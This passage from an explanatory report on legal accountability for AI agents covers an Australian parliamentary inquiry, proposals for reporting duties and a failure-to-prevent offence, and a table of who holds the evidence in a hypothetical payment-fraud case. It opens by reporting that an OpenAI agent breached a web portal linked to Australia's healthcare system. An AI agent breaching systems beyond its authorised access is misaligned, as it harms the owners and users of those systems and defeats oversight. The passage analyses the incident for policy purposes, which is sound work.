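Australia has been considering another way to hold companies responsible. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system, and the breach wasn't disclosed until September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee responded in October by recommending placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

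The committee's final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A separate rapid review made 18 more. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) says these include a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

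A failure-to-prevent offence could avoid arguments about whether anyone at the company intended what its agent did. Depending on the wording, prosecutors might only have to connect the agent to the company and show that the company's precautions were inadequate. They would still need that connection, which Hugging Face and OpenAI made only because OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials. A duty to report would help, because an agent's victim may not know which company to ask.

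### Who holds the evidence

Each approach requires different evidence, and the party that needs it often doesn't have it.

| Rule or proposal | What someone has to show | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Act, section 9 | The instruction came from Ana or her assistant | The bank, in its login and session records |
| Model Law, Article 7 | Who used the assistant, and for what purpose | Ana's firm, in its instructions and settings |
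| Model Law, Article 8 | What Ana could have expected and what the bank should have known | The vendor, in its product information; the bank, in its fraud checks |
| A claim affected by AB 316 | The vendor's fault and the cause of the loss | The vendor, in its transcripts and tests; Ana, in her mailbox |
| A-corp | A valid certificate and a registered owner | The service that accepted the action; the registry |
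| Yao's framework | The prompts, tool calls, permissions and approvals | The vendor or the operator |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | The company's precautions | The company |

Ana's bank can prove on its own that it received a valid request, but to show that the assistant lacked adequate safeguards, her firm needs records from the vendor, the company it wants to sue. UNCITRAL lists operation logs among the information that could make automated contracts more traceable, but accepts that users may not be able to get them from a third-party provider. Article 9 of the Model Law leaves it to other laws to impose any duty to disclose them.

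Yao would require whichever company controls the logging to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If the records were missing or selective, a court could presume that the full records would have hurt that company's case, or make the company prove that it wasn't at fault. This would discourage vendors from keeping poor records, but some delete prompts because their customers want privacy. A court would have to decide whether a vendor deleted records routinely or to protect itself. That would be easier if Ana's firm had written to the vendor on the afternoon of the fraud to say when the payment was made and ask it to preserve the session.
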